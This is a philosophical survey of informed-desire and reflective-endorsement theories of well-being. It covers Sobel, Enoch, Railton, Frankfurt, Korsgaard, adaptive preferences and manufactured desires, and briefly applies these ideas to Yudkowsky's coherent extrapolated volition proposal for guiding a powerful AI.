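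In Shemmer's example, my fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion and now wants me to convert too. Nothing he knows rules out converting or makes it unreasonable to remain as I am. Shemmer argues that an informed self should not give advice that he could not justify, even in principle, to someone whom his actual self has good reason to trust. That seems right, and it would also rule out advice based on the horror of drinking. But if we accept only preferences that the informed self can justify, the justification seems to matter more than the preference.

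Lewis can accept that our dispositions have no further basis. On his theory, for something to be a value, it is enough that we would value it if we imagined it fully. The drawback is that what is valuable then seems to depend on how human beings happen to be made. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort".

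Smith's theory seems to fall between the two options. On his account, fully rational people let facts change their desires and also make those desires more coherent. Greater coherence is an improvement by the standards of reason, and people can pursue it without knowing in advance what is worth wanting. But someone's desires could be both coherent and cruel. Smith expects that such a person would come to agree with everyone else after enough reflection, and he points out that moral argument often produces agreement.

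We would still need to know why fully rational people agreed. If they would all give up cruelty because they saw what was wrong with it, then what they saw is the reason to give it up, and their agreement is only a sign that they saw it. If they would agree only because human brains are alike, their agreement has no more authority than agreement caused by a drug in the water supply.

### Enoch's watch

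In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch objects to any theory on which preferences, or other responses, make things valuable but only idealised responses count. We have reason to check a watch's battery before relying on it, because the time does not depend on the watch and a faulty watch may get it wrong. But if the watch's reading *made* it that time, we would have no such reason, because any reading would be correct. Similarly, if people's preferences make things good for them, Enoch asks why we should improve those preferences before consulting them.

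Idealising preferences needs a justification beyond the fact that actual preferences give the wrong results, as they do for Lonnie and his milk. Without one, adjusting the definition until it gives the results we want is ad hoc. Lewis suggested that idealising fits our ordinary practice, since people who wonder whether something is good often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that imagination helps them discover values that are already there.

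Enoch makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value. This exception is a large one because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Lewis and Railton all presented their theories in this spirit. Sobel also doubts that anyone chose full information in order to get particular results. It is so hard to discover what a fully informed person would want that a philosopher seeking particular results would be unlikely to choose that standard.

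### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel's main reply to Enoch is that information shows people what their options are really like. If someone is badly misinformed about a thing they want, they want it only as they falsely imagine it. In Sobel's example, a woman wants to marry her sweetheart as she pictures him. If she would lose this desire once she pictured the marriage accurately, then in a sense she never wanted that marriage. So someone who thinks a person's desires determine their good has a natural reason to prefer informed desires, which are more truly desires for their objects.

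He illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream flavour a person likes best. The testers might have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They can do this without any idea which flavour she will like best. They want her to get right what each flavour tastes like, which is not a fact about value. Enoch had assumed that an idealising procedure must aim either at facts about value or at nothing.

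This answers the complaint that idealising is ad hoc, but it is less clear that it tells us which changes of desire to trust. Testers often hide the brand and price from the taster because these facts, though true, would affect her preference in the wrong way. If someone told her that the vanilla ice cream contained a secretion from beavers, she might lose her taste for it, as the man in Hubin's example did for tripe. Sobel wants the informed person to have a complete and accurate understanding of each option, so he would presumably tell her. But then the ice cream test cannot explain why her reaction has authority, since a good tester might well not have told her.

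A Humean may also object that the taster wanted an enjoyable ice cream all along and only learned from the test which flavour to choose, just as the man with the petrol could have learned from a label which bottle held gin. Sobel considers this suggestion and links it to Hubin's view that only our actual intrinsic desires count. Hubin takes disappointment with something we thought we wanted as a sign that we never intrinsically desired it. On that view we don't need idealised preferences, because facts are useful only for working out how to satisfy the intrinsic desires we have. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* also appeals to the actual person, holding that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to their own.

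Enoch thinks that a concern about alien ends should lead these theorists to rely on actual desires of every kind. Railton, for example, wanted a person's good to suit and engage them, and Enoch observes that it is supposed to engage the actual person rather than an imaginary adviser. Sobel answers that nobody feels alienated from a preference just because they need information to form it. We ask locals which restaurants are good, and we don't feel threatened that their answers may change what we want for dinner. He adds that people can feel alienated from desires they do have, as an addict might.

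The restaurant example works because the visitor stays much the same person after hearing the answer. It gives less support to deferring to someone who has learned everything. Dorsey argues that the central idea of such theories requires us to idealise desires, but not in the way most of their defenders do. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply either, and continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

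### Living every life

Sobel's defence depends on the informed self having an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Fifteen years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he had argued that nobody could have such an idea of every life open to them, and concluded that defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable.

Suppose we want to know whether Martin, who dreamed of living alone on an island, would be better off there or in the city. His informed self could read a detailed report on each life, but some things are hard to know without experiencing them. Martin could read everything written about solitude and still be surprised by his first winter alone. So perhaps the informed self has to live both lives, and every other life Martin might lead.

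Martin might live these lives one after another and remember them all, but each would change what the next was like for him. After forty years of silence on the island, he would find the city unbearably loud, but a Martin who had never left the city would not. Sobel's own example is a first kiss. Someone who has lived through many first kisses can no longer find out what it is like to be kissed for the first time.

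Alternatively, the informed self could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He would then experience the city as an ordinary city-dweller does. But suppose the hermit died sure that he would not have wanted to live anywhere else, and the city-dweller felt the same about the city. When the memories return, the informed self has to compare the two lives. If he has the hermit's tastes, he will remember the city's parties as noise, and if he has the city-dweller's, he will remember the island as an empty place. If he has a third set of tastes, we need to know why those should decide what is good for Martin.

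Connie Rosati made a similar point in 1995. According to Shemmer's summary, Rosati and Sobel both object that the informed self would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, although taking up one excludes the others. Rosati also doubted that people would accept what their fully informed self wanted for them. They might protest that this self was not really them, and the information could even have given it character traits that they find repugnant. She did not think that the informed self had to be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its point of view addressed the concerns that had led the actual person to seek advice.

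Don Loeb, also writing in 1995, argued that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motivations, even those concerning the actual person, could be relevant to that person's good. This makes it difficult to answer Sobel by saying that an ideal mind could compare lives in ways no human mind could. Such a mind could perhaps hold the hermit's and the city-dweller's points of view together without confusion, but Martin has less reason to care what it wants for him the less it resembles his own.

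A more promising reply is that the comparison does not have to be perfect. We can judge, without living both, that a life spent reading good books is better than one spent being beaten. An informed self might compare lives in pairs, get the easy cases right and leave some pairs unranked, just as a definition of baldness is no worse for leaving some heads unclassified. But Sobel justified idealising on the ground that it would provide a perfect forecast, and he accepts that this justification weakens the further an idealisation falls short of one. He nevertheless thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being available.

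Sometimes no amount of experience would help, because the preferences depend on the choice. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone considering marriage who knows that they will prefer to be single if they marry and prefer to be married if they stay single. They may have no false beliefs about either life, but their preferences cannot provide a stable standard for comparing the two.

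### When the order of learning matters

People with the same information may want different things because they learned it in a different order, as the example of tripe suggested. Suppose Ines is deciding whether to spend her retirement sailing or gardening. At the start, her desire to garden has strength 6 and her desire to sail has strength 5. To find out what sailing is like, she will experience one calm dawn at sea and one storm.

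Normally the dawn would strengthen her desire to sail by 4 and the storm would weaken it by 4, but what she already feels affects how she reacts. If she sees the dawn first, her desire rises from 5 to 9. She now loves sailing, so the storm seems mostly an adventure and lowers her desire only to 8, and she buys a boat. If the storm comes first, her desire falls from 5 to 1. Sailing now frightens her, so a calm dawn feels like waiting for the next storm and raises her desire only to 2, and she stays in the garden.

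By the end, she knows what a dawn and a storm at sea are like, whichever came first. If each experience had a fixed effect, the order would make no difference, since 5 + 4 − 4 and 5 − 4 + 4 are equal. The standard rule for updating probabilities guarantees that someone who learns two facts ends up with the same probabilities in either order, but there is no such guarantee for desires.

Railton recognised this problem. He suggests that we can often predict how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. By adding up many such changes, we might work out what a fully informed person would want. Railton notes that this works only if the order of the changes does not affect the result, and calls this "a big 'if'". He also says that an informed self could find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several different lives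 would be equally good. But this does not describe Ines, since one version of her clearly prefers the boat and the other clearly prefers the garden.

We could say that sailing is better for Ines only if she would prefer it after learning about it in every possible order. The question would then have no answer in her case, which is acceptable if such cases are rare. But people most want advice about careers, marriages and where to live, where early experiences seem especially likely to affect how people respond to later ones.

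A rationalist might say instead that one version of Ines has responded better than the other. Perhaps fear kept the second from appreciating the dawn, or infatuation made the first too casual about a storm that could have drowned her. Either diagnosis might be correct, but to make it we have to know how much the dawn and the storm really count for and against sailing. Once we know that, we can work out what is good for Ines without appealing to her informed preference.

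In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed guiding a very powerful AI by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they diverged, so it would not have to choose between two versions of Ines. But the proposal faces the same dilemma about authority. If more knowledge would merely cause people to want something, it is unclear why an AI should bring it about. If they would want it because they had recognised good reasons, those reasons seem to be what would justify the AI in acting. Yudkowsky can accept the second answer more easily than Railton can, because his method for deciding what an AI should do could be a way of discovering what is good rather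 than a definition of it.

### Informed enough

Many of the problems with impossible lives arise because the theories require full information. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, agrees that theories requiring complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities are untenable. He defends a more modest kind, on which people are better off when they get what they prefer, provided their preferences are reasonably consistent and based on accurate information and considered judgement about their options. How much they need to know can vary with the person and the choice. Someone choosing between two flats should know about the rent and the damp, but doesn't need to know what it is like to be a hermit.

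Some economists, including Robert Sugden, object that people do not already have a consistent set of informed preferences that others could discover. Fumagalli replies that his theory does not need to assume that they do. We can check whether a preference rests on accurate information and fits with the person's other preferences without supposing that the person already had it.

He illustrates this with a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel for people whose choices depend on how someone presents the options. On this method, one option is clearly better for a person than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. If their choices vary with the presentation, we draw no conclusion about which is better unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake. Suppose a tenant will pay up to £700 a month for a flat when the agent shows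 it to her last, and up to £800 when he shows it to her first. We can conclude that she would be better off renting it at £650 and worse off renting it at £900, but we can't conclude either at £750.

This is a sensible way to treat a tenant, and a modest theorist could treat Ines's retirement the same way. It also means the theory can answer fewer questions. Martin's decision about the island will always depend on things he can't know until he has lived there, so it is unclear when he would be informed enough for his preference to settle what is good for him.

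Fumagalli also considers Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson's objection that preferring something does not make it good for us, however well informed we are. They think preferences are at most evidence of what benefits people. Fumagalli answers that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off. Misinformed people often fail to achieve their own goals, and people with circular preferences can end up paying repeatedly to get back to where they started.

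These are good reasons to respect informed preferences, but they do not favour Fumagalli's view over Hausman and McPherson's. If preferences are evidence of what is good for us, better-informed preferences should be better evidence. Fumagalli adds that people disagree about only some cases, and that in many others informed preferences clearly match what benefits the person. But Hausman and McPherson can accept those cases too. A government deciding whether to make landlords disclose damp might not need to decide which view is right, because both sides would tell it to inform the tenants and let them choose.

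Fumagalli's conditions concern what people know and how well their preferences fit together. They do not require that the preferences were formed by any particular psychological process. This would matter more if someone had shaped the tenants' preferences on purpose. Suppose a landlord secretly gave his tenants a drug that made them like small, dark rooms. They could still meet both conditions by knowing everything about his flats and choosing between them with perfect consistency.

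## Reflective endorsement and manufactured desires

The landlord's tenants know everything about his flats, but they have never considered whether they are glad that they like small, dark rooms. If one of them found out about the drug, she might still like such rooms but wish she didn't. Several philosophers think that a desire counts as a person's own, or gives them a reason to act, only if they approve of it on reflection.

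The best-known theory of this kind comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Besides first-order desires to do things, people have second-order desires about which desires to have. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to crave the drug so that she can understand her patients, yet be determined never to take it. Frankfurt calls a desire for a particular desire to move one to act a second-order volition. He calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he counts small children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons.

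Frankfurt describes three addicts who all give in to their cravings. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it. The second, a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The third is delighted to be addicted, and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

Suppose we tell all three men everything about the drug, including how good the next dose will feel and what it will do to their health, and none of their cravings changes. Brandt's test would count all three cravings as rational. Frankfurt can still distinguish the men. The first has identified himself with his desire to abstain, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. He has all the facts about the drug, but they don't include which of his desires he identifies with.

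*Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005) argues that a desire on its own gives us no reason to act, only the problem of whether to accept it or disown it. Frankfurt imagines suddenly finding in himself a desire to kill the son he loves. He thinks this desire gives him no reason at all to shoot, because he disowns it. He thinks it would be preposterous to say, as the weighing model implies, that he has a weak reason to shoot which stronger reasons override.

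Humeans can accept much of this. Hubin, a Humean, thinks the most compelling objection to the view that every desire provides a reason is that people have desires they don't identify with. He suggests that we have reason to satisfy any desire that does not conflict with our values. Chang's whim to turn a cartwheel would then provide a reason, but the unwilling addict's craving would not. All our reasons would still depend on our own attitudes, so a theory can include endorsement without implying that facts can be reasons for intrinsic desires.

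### What gives the endorsing desire its authority

The unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving is also a desire, and he might disown it too. Suppose he wants to abstain only because a strict father taught him to be ashamed of pleasure, and he wishes he could lose the shame. We would then need to consult his third-order desires to decide whether the second-order one is really his, and perhaps his fourth-order desires to decide about the third.

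Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) presses this objection by asking whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires. If he doesn't care which of them wins, they are just more competing desires. Frankfurt had foreseen the regress, and answered that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to ask more questions does not explain why this desire, rather than the one it opposes, is the person's own.

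Watson looks instead at what people value. A person's values are roughly the ends and principles they would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. People usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. An addict who thinks a sober life is worth having will also want to act on his desire for sobriety, but his view of sobriety comes first. This makes it easier to see how facts could matter, since a fact about sobriety can bear directly on whether it is worth having. But appealing to values does not solve the problem of manufactured desires for people whose upbringing has shaped their values as well as their appetites.

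In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt relies on wholeheartedness. A person is wholehearted when no desire, at any level, conflicts with the one that moves them. The addict with the strict father is not wholehearted about abstaining, because part of him resents the shame behind it. A woman who loves her daughter wholeheartedly needs no further desire to confirm her love, because nothing in her opposes it. This answers the regress better than a decision to stop asking, because wholeheartedness consists in how all her desires fit together, not in a further desire.

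It explains why she has no doubts about her love, but not whether she ought to have any. Frankfurt accepts this. He writes that love requires no reasons and that "it can have anything as its cause". Facts can still correct her love in some ways. She might learn that the thing she loves is not what she took it to be, that two of her loves conflict, or that she cares about something less than she supposed. Frankfurt thinks that once she knows as much as possible about herself and the things she cares about, "there is nothing else to get right".

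### Korsgaard's test

Korsgaard expects more from reflection. In *The Sources of Normativity*, the person who steps back from an impulse asks whether she could will the principle of acting on it as a law, rather than looking for another desire to support it. Korsgaard illustrates the test with three principles based on an example in Plato: keeping my weapon because I want it, refusing to return your weapon because I want it, and refusing to return your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second is bad. It has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the third, so the problem must be how the purpose and the act go together.

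Another of her examples shows how reflection can undermine a feeling. A lawyer discovers that a dead client, who had left his money to medical research, later made a valid will leaving it to a worthless nephew. She could easily suppress the new will, but she would disapprove of herself for doing so. She has read Hume and believes that people disapprove of such acts because they are usually harmful. Suppressing this will would do only good, so she may decide that her disapproval is poorly grounded here and set it aside. But Korsgaard points out that the lawyer can also ask why she should care about doing good, and it seems she could question any answer in the same way.

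For Korsgaard, the questioning ends with practical identity, a description under which a person values themselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a religion. The principles a person can will as laws depend on this identity, but she admits that the test does not determine which identity to have. According to *Refleksja jako źródło autorytetu* (Warmbier, 2021), critics including G. A. Cohen and Thomas Nagel object that the test is purely formal, so even a mafia boss can pass it.

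Korsgaard also argues against the mafia boss that nobody can act without some practical identity, and that we need one because we are human. She concludes that anyone who acts on reasons must value their own humanity, and argues separately that they must value other people's too. If she is right, the boss's loyalty to his gang conflicts with a deeper identity that he cannot give up. But it is doubtful that he must value his own humanity. Being human may be a condition of his having any reasons, as a heartbeat is, without being something he must value for its own sake. Warmbier also concludes that Korsgaard fails to establish the authority of reflection, and suggests basing the test on Aristotle's model of practical reason instead of Kant's.

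### Surgery that makes someone want whatever happens

A tenant who finds out about the landlord's drug might disown her taste for dark rooms. But the landlord could instead use a drug that also made her glad to have the taste. Frankfurt considered a similar case in 1971, in which one person deliberately turns another into a willing addict. He thought both could be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light. In the lectures, he adds that what counts is our current effort to manage ourselves, "not the story of how we came to be in the situation".

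*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, adapted from Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which scientists offer to simulate any experience we like. Most people think that plugging in would not be good for them, which is a problem for the theory that only pleasure is good for us. In the new version, scientists instead operate on the customer's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated again, but she also has no motive to change anything and sinks into "a pitiable lethargy". If satisfying our desires is what makes us better off, the operation appears to make her much better off.

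Suppose a patient, Nora, has new desires that make her want whatever actually happens. When her house burns down, she is pleased. Since her having these desires is also something that actually happens, she wants to have them, and she wants to want to have them. She has no conflict at any level, so she meets the standard of wholeheartedness better than any of us. More information would not help her either, because she would welcome any news she read.

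Frankfurt has two good replies. He thinks caring about something involves wanting to keep wanting it and being ready to revive the desire if it starts to fade. Nora would be just as happy if any of her desires disappeared, so by that standard she doesn't care about anything. Frankfurt also thinks no rational person could want death, injury or misery for their own sake, and Nora wants every epidemic. He would call her will deformed, but he wouldn't say she had made a mistake.

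But neither reply helps with the tenant's case, because liking small, dark rooms is not inhuman, and a drug could make her devoted to them for life.

### Judging the change by old or new desires

*The Desire Machine* asks which desires we should use to judge whether a change of desire is good for someone. If we use the desires she has before the change, almost every change seems to count as bad. Someone who stops wanting a thing stops trying to get it, so she is less likely to get it, which is bad by the standard of her original desire. On this view, we should never have given up our childhood desires, such as the desire to be an astronaut.

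Many desires are conditional on our still having them. A man who wants coffee tomorrow probably wants it only if he will still feel like coffee, so he loses nothing by going off it overnight. People also often want to discover new interests. But some desires are unconditional. A young socialist wants an equal society whether or not she will still want one at fifty, and would regard losing her convictions as a disaster. Even if she would lose them by learning something important about economics, judged by her present desires, that is still a loss. Judging a change by the desires a person had before it is therefore least reliable when she has something to learn about her deepest commitments.

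If we judge a change in a woman's desires by the desires she would have afterwards, she would approve of any change. If she came to want a trip to Mars, she would be glad she wanted it, and the same is true of taking up woodworking. We might break the tie by choosing the desire she is more likely to satisfy. If both desires would have strength 4, and her chances of satisfying them are 0.001 for Mars and 0.9 for woodworking, her expected satisfaction is 0.004 for Mars and 3.6 for woodworking. But an equally strong desire for whatever is going to happen anyway would have a chance of 1 and an expected satisfaction of 4, so the same reasoning favours Nora's operation over woodworking.

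People do something similar without surgery. When they change their desires because they cannot satisfy the old ones, philosophers call the new desires adaptive preferences. An example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a girl wants to be an engineer, but her school does not teach physics to girls, and she gradually comes to want only the life that is open to her. Suppose also that a dancer loses the use of a leg and comes to love painting. Both are content with their new lives, though they lost something they used to want, but most of us would still worry more about the girl.

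### Requiring coherence

We might instead require a change to make a person's desires more coherent. *The Desire Machine* lists some plausible conditions for coherence, such as not wanting both a thing and its opposite, and wanting the means to one's ends. This requirement is modeled on reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their beliefs to one another until no tensions remain. Nora's new desires may be coherent with one another, but they are not a coherent extension of her old ones, so the operation does not meet the requirement.

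One of the listed conditions is that people should not desire what they know to be impossible. This would count against the widow who longs to talk to her dead husband, though we found no reason to call her irrational. It would also count in favour of the girl's giving up on engineering once she knew that nobody would ever let her do it, which is the kind of adaptation we hoped coherence would help us criticise.

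The paper's first objection to the coherence approach is that desires have no equivalent of observation. While we make our beliefs coherent, we keep seeing and hearing new things, which can disrupt a coherent but false set of beliefs. Without similar input, it is unclear what would keep a coherent set of desires connected to anything outside it.

*The Desire Machine* describes Dale Dorsey's view that we should make our beliefs about value coherent, rather than our desires, and that the missing data are people's judgements about how good a life is, based on living it. The paper replies that Nora would judge her life to be excellent. It adds that each of us lives only one life and so has only one piece of data, which is too little to guide changes of desire over time.

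The second reply seems too strict. People can judge parts of their lives, and someone who has been both a soldier and a teacher has at least two experiences to compare, even if her present tastes affect how she remembers the army. Dorsey could also challenge the first reply, because Nora would have given the same verdict if her house had not burned down, or if she had spent her life in prison. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees whatever the temperature gives us no information about the room, and we could likewise refuse to count a judgement that would have been the same however the person's life had gone.

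This would exclude Nora's judgement, but we still need to say what a good judgement responds to. If it responds to how good the life is, then lives are good or bad independently of the judgement, and Dorsey's data are only evidence of how good they are. If the judgement itself makes the life good, it is harder to say why an unvarying judgement should not count. Nor would this exclude judgements produced by a subtler operation. Surgeons could make a prisoner love her cell and hate every other way of living, and her judgements would then vary greatly from one life to another.

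*The Desire Machine* also objects that coherence is both too permissive and too strict a standard. Someone with no desires is coherent, but would be better off with some. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia was coherent with his other desires. And most adults' desires are not a coherent extension of the ones they had at five, though growing up wasn't irrational.

A defender could say that growing up consists of thousands of small steps, each of which fits fairly well with what came before. But the surgeons could also work in small steps, so if coherence allows every small change, it eventually allows the machine. For example, they could make Nora enjoy the rain on Monday and stop minding the neighbours' drums on Tuesday.

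Even if a coherence rule ruled out the operation, it would not determine how well Nora fares afterwards. She would have been wrong to agree to it, but if well-being is just the satisfaction of desires, she would now be better off than before. As the paper reasonably argues, it is strange to say both when only her own good was at stake in the decision.

### Desires that fit their objects

The paper's own solution is to compare desires with attitudes such as fear and admiration. Fear fits something that could harm us, and admiration fits something admirable. A desire represents its object as good, and it fits if the object is desirable. The better a desire fits, the more a person gains from satisfying it. Nora now wants every injustice in the world, and satisfying such desires does her little or no good.

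Well-being is then a sum of satisfied desires weighted by how well they fit. The paper gives no numbers, but a simple example suggests a difficulty. Suppose Nora had 10 satisfied desires before the operation, each with a fit of 0.9, for a total of 9. Afterwards she has 1,000 satisfied desires with an average fit of only 0.1, for a total of 100, so by this measure she is still better off after the operation. Some of her new desires even fit very well, since every day children she has never met recover from illnesses, and she now wants each of them to recover.

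Fit alone does not avoid this problem, but it seems the theory could do so by subtracting something when an appalling desire is satisfied, or by limiting how much a person gains from events that have nothing to do with her life.

The solution also gives up part of subjectivism, the view that what is good for a person depends only on their own attitudes. An injustice is not desirable just because Nora wants it. The paper presents this as a modest concession, because what is desirable can still differ between individuals. Dog food, for example, is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. This allows for differences of taste and ability. But a committed Humean will think the solution concedes the main point, since some desires would now be mistaken by a standard that does not come from anyone's desires.

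### Where a desire came from and what supports it

Fit is a property of a desire, so we cannot infer from it whether the person acquired the desire in a good way. Pigliucci (2013), in *The problem with suspiciously formed desires*, reports a talk by the philosopher Adam Elga, who thinks we should care about a desire's grounds and not its source. If you discover that you want to drink the water on your desk only because an assassin tampered with your preferences, you have an excellent reason to reconsider, because the water is probably poisoned. But the assassin's involvement matters only as evidence about the water.

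According to Elga, learning a preference's source gives us reason to reassess it only in three circumstances. The source may be evidence against something the preference depends on, as with the water. It may be evidence that this isn't what we really prefer. Or it may reveal a conflict with other preferences that should take priority. Suspicious sources worry us because they often come with one of these problems. If none is present, we can keep the preference. Someone who finds their old friends dull after starting antidepressants might be suffering from a side effect, but the drug might also have helped them notice something true about their friends.

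The first circumstance is easy to apply to derived desires, such as the wish to drink the water, but it can apply to intrinsic desires only if rational revision is possible. If facts can count for or against wanting something for its own sake, we can ask the tenant what she sees in dark rooms and whether they are really like that. Nora can say only that the fire happened, and that is not a merit of the fire. We can also distinguish the girl from the dancer. If the dancer loves painting for what it offers, her injury only led her to discover it. If the girl decided that engineering was dull because she could not do it, her exclusion was no evidence for that belief. But if she also found real merits in another kind of life, her new desire could be well grounded even though the school treated her unjustly.

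On this view, even a pill can lead to a well-grounded desire. Suppose a pill makes the callous digger notice the soldiers' families, and their distress leads him to stop wanting to dig. Their distress is his reason, and the pill only enabled him to respond to it.

If rational revision is impossible, we cannot judge changes of intrinsic desire in this way. A theory can instead appeal to the person's earlier desires, which condemn the tenant's change because she never wanted anyone to drug her. But this standard would not condemn the landlord if he had raised his own daughter in a basement and taught her to love it, because she would have had no earlier desires for him to override. The standard would also count against curing a bigot of his hatred if he had wanted to keep it.

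The other option is a rule about acceptable causes, which might permit experience and conversation but forbid surgery and secret drugs. Such a rule is hard to justify on principle. Pigliucci points out that someone may prefer classical music to modern atonal music because of what they happened to hear as a child, and he does not think this obliges them to reconsider the preference. We could ask whether the tenant would still endorse her taste if she knew its history, but an effective enough drug would make her approve of the history too.

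Perhaps the rule should forbid secretly shaping others' desires for one's own benefit. That rule explains well what the landlord did wrong, and a Humean can accept it, but it does not show that the drug was bad for his tenants. If the same chemical had leaked into the water supply by accident, they would like the same rooms without anyone having manipulated them.
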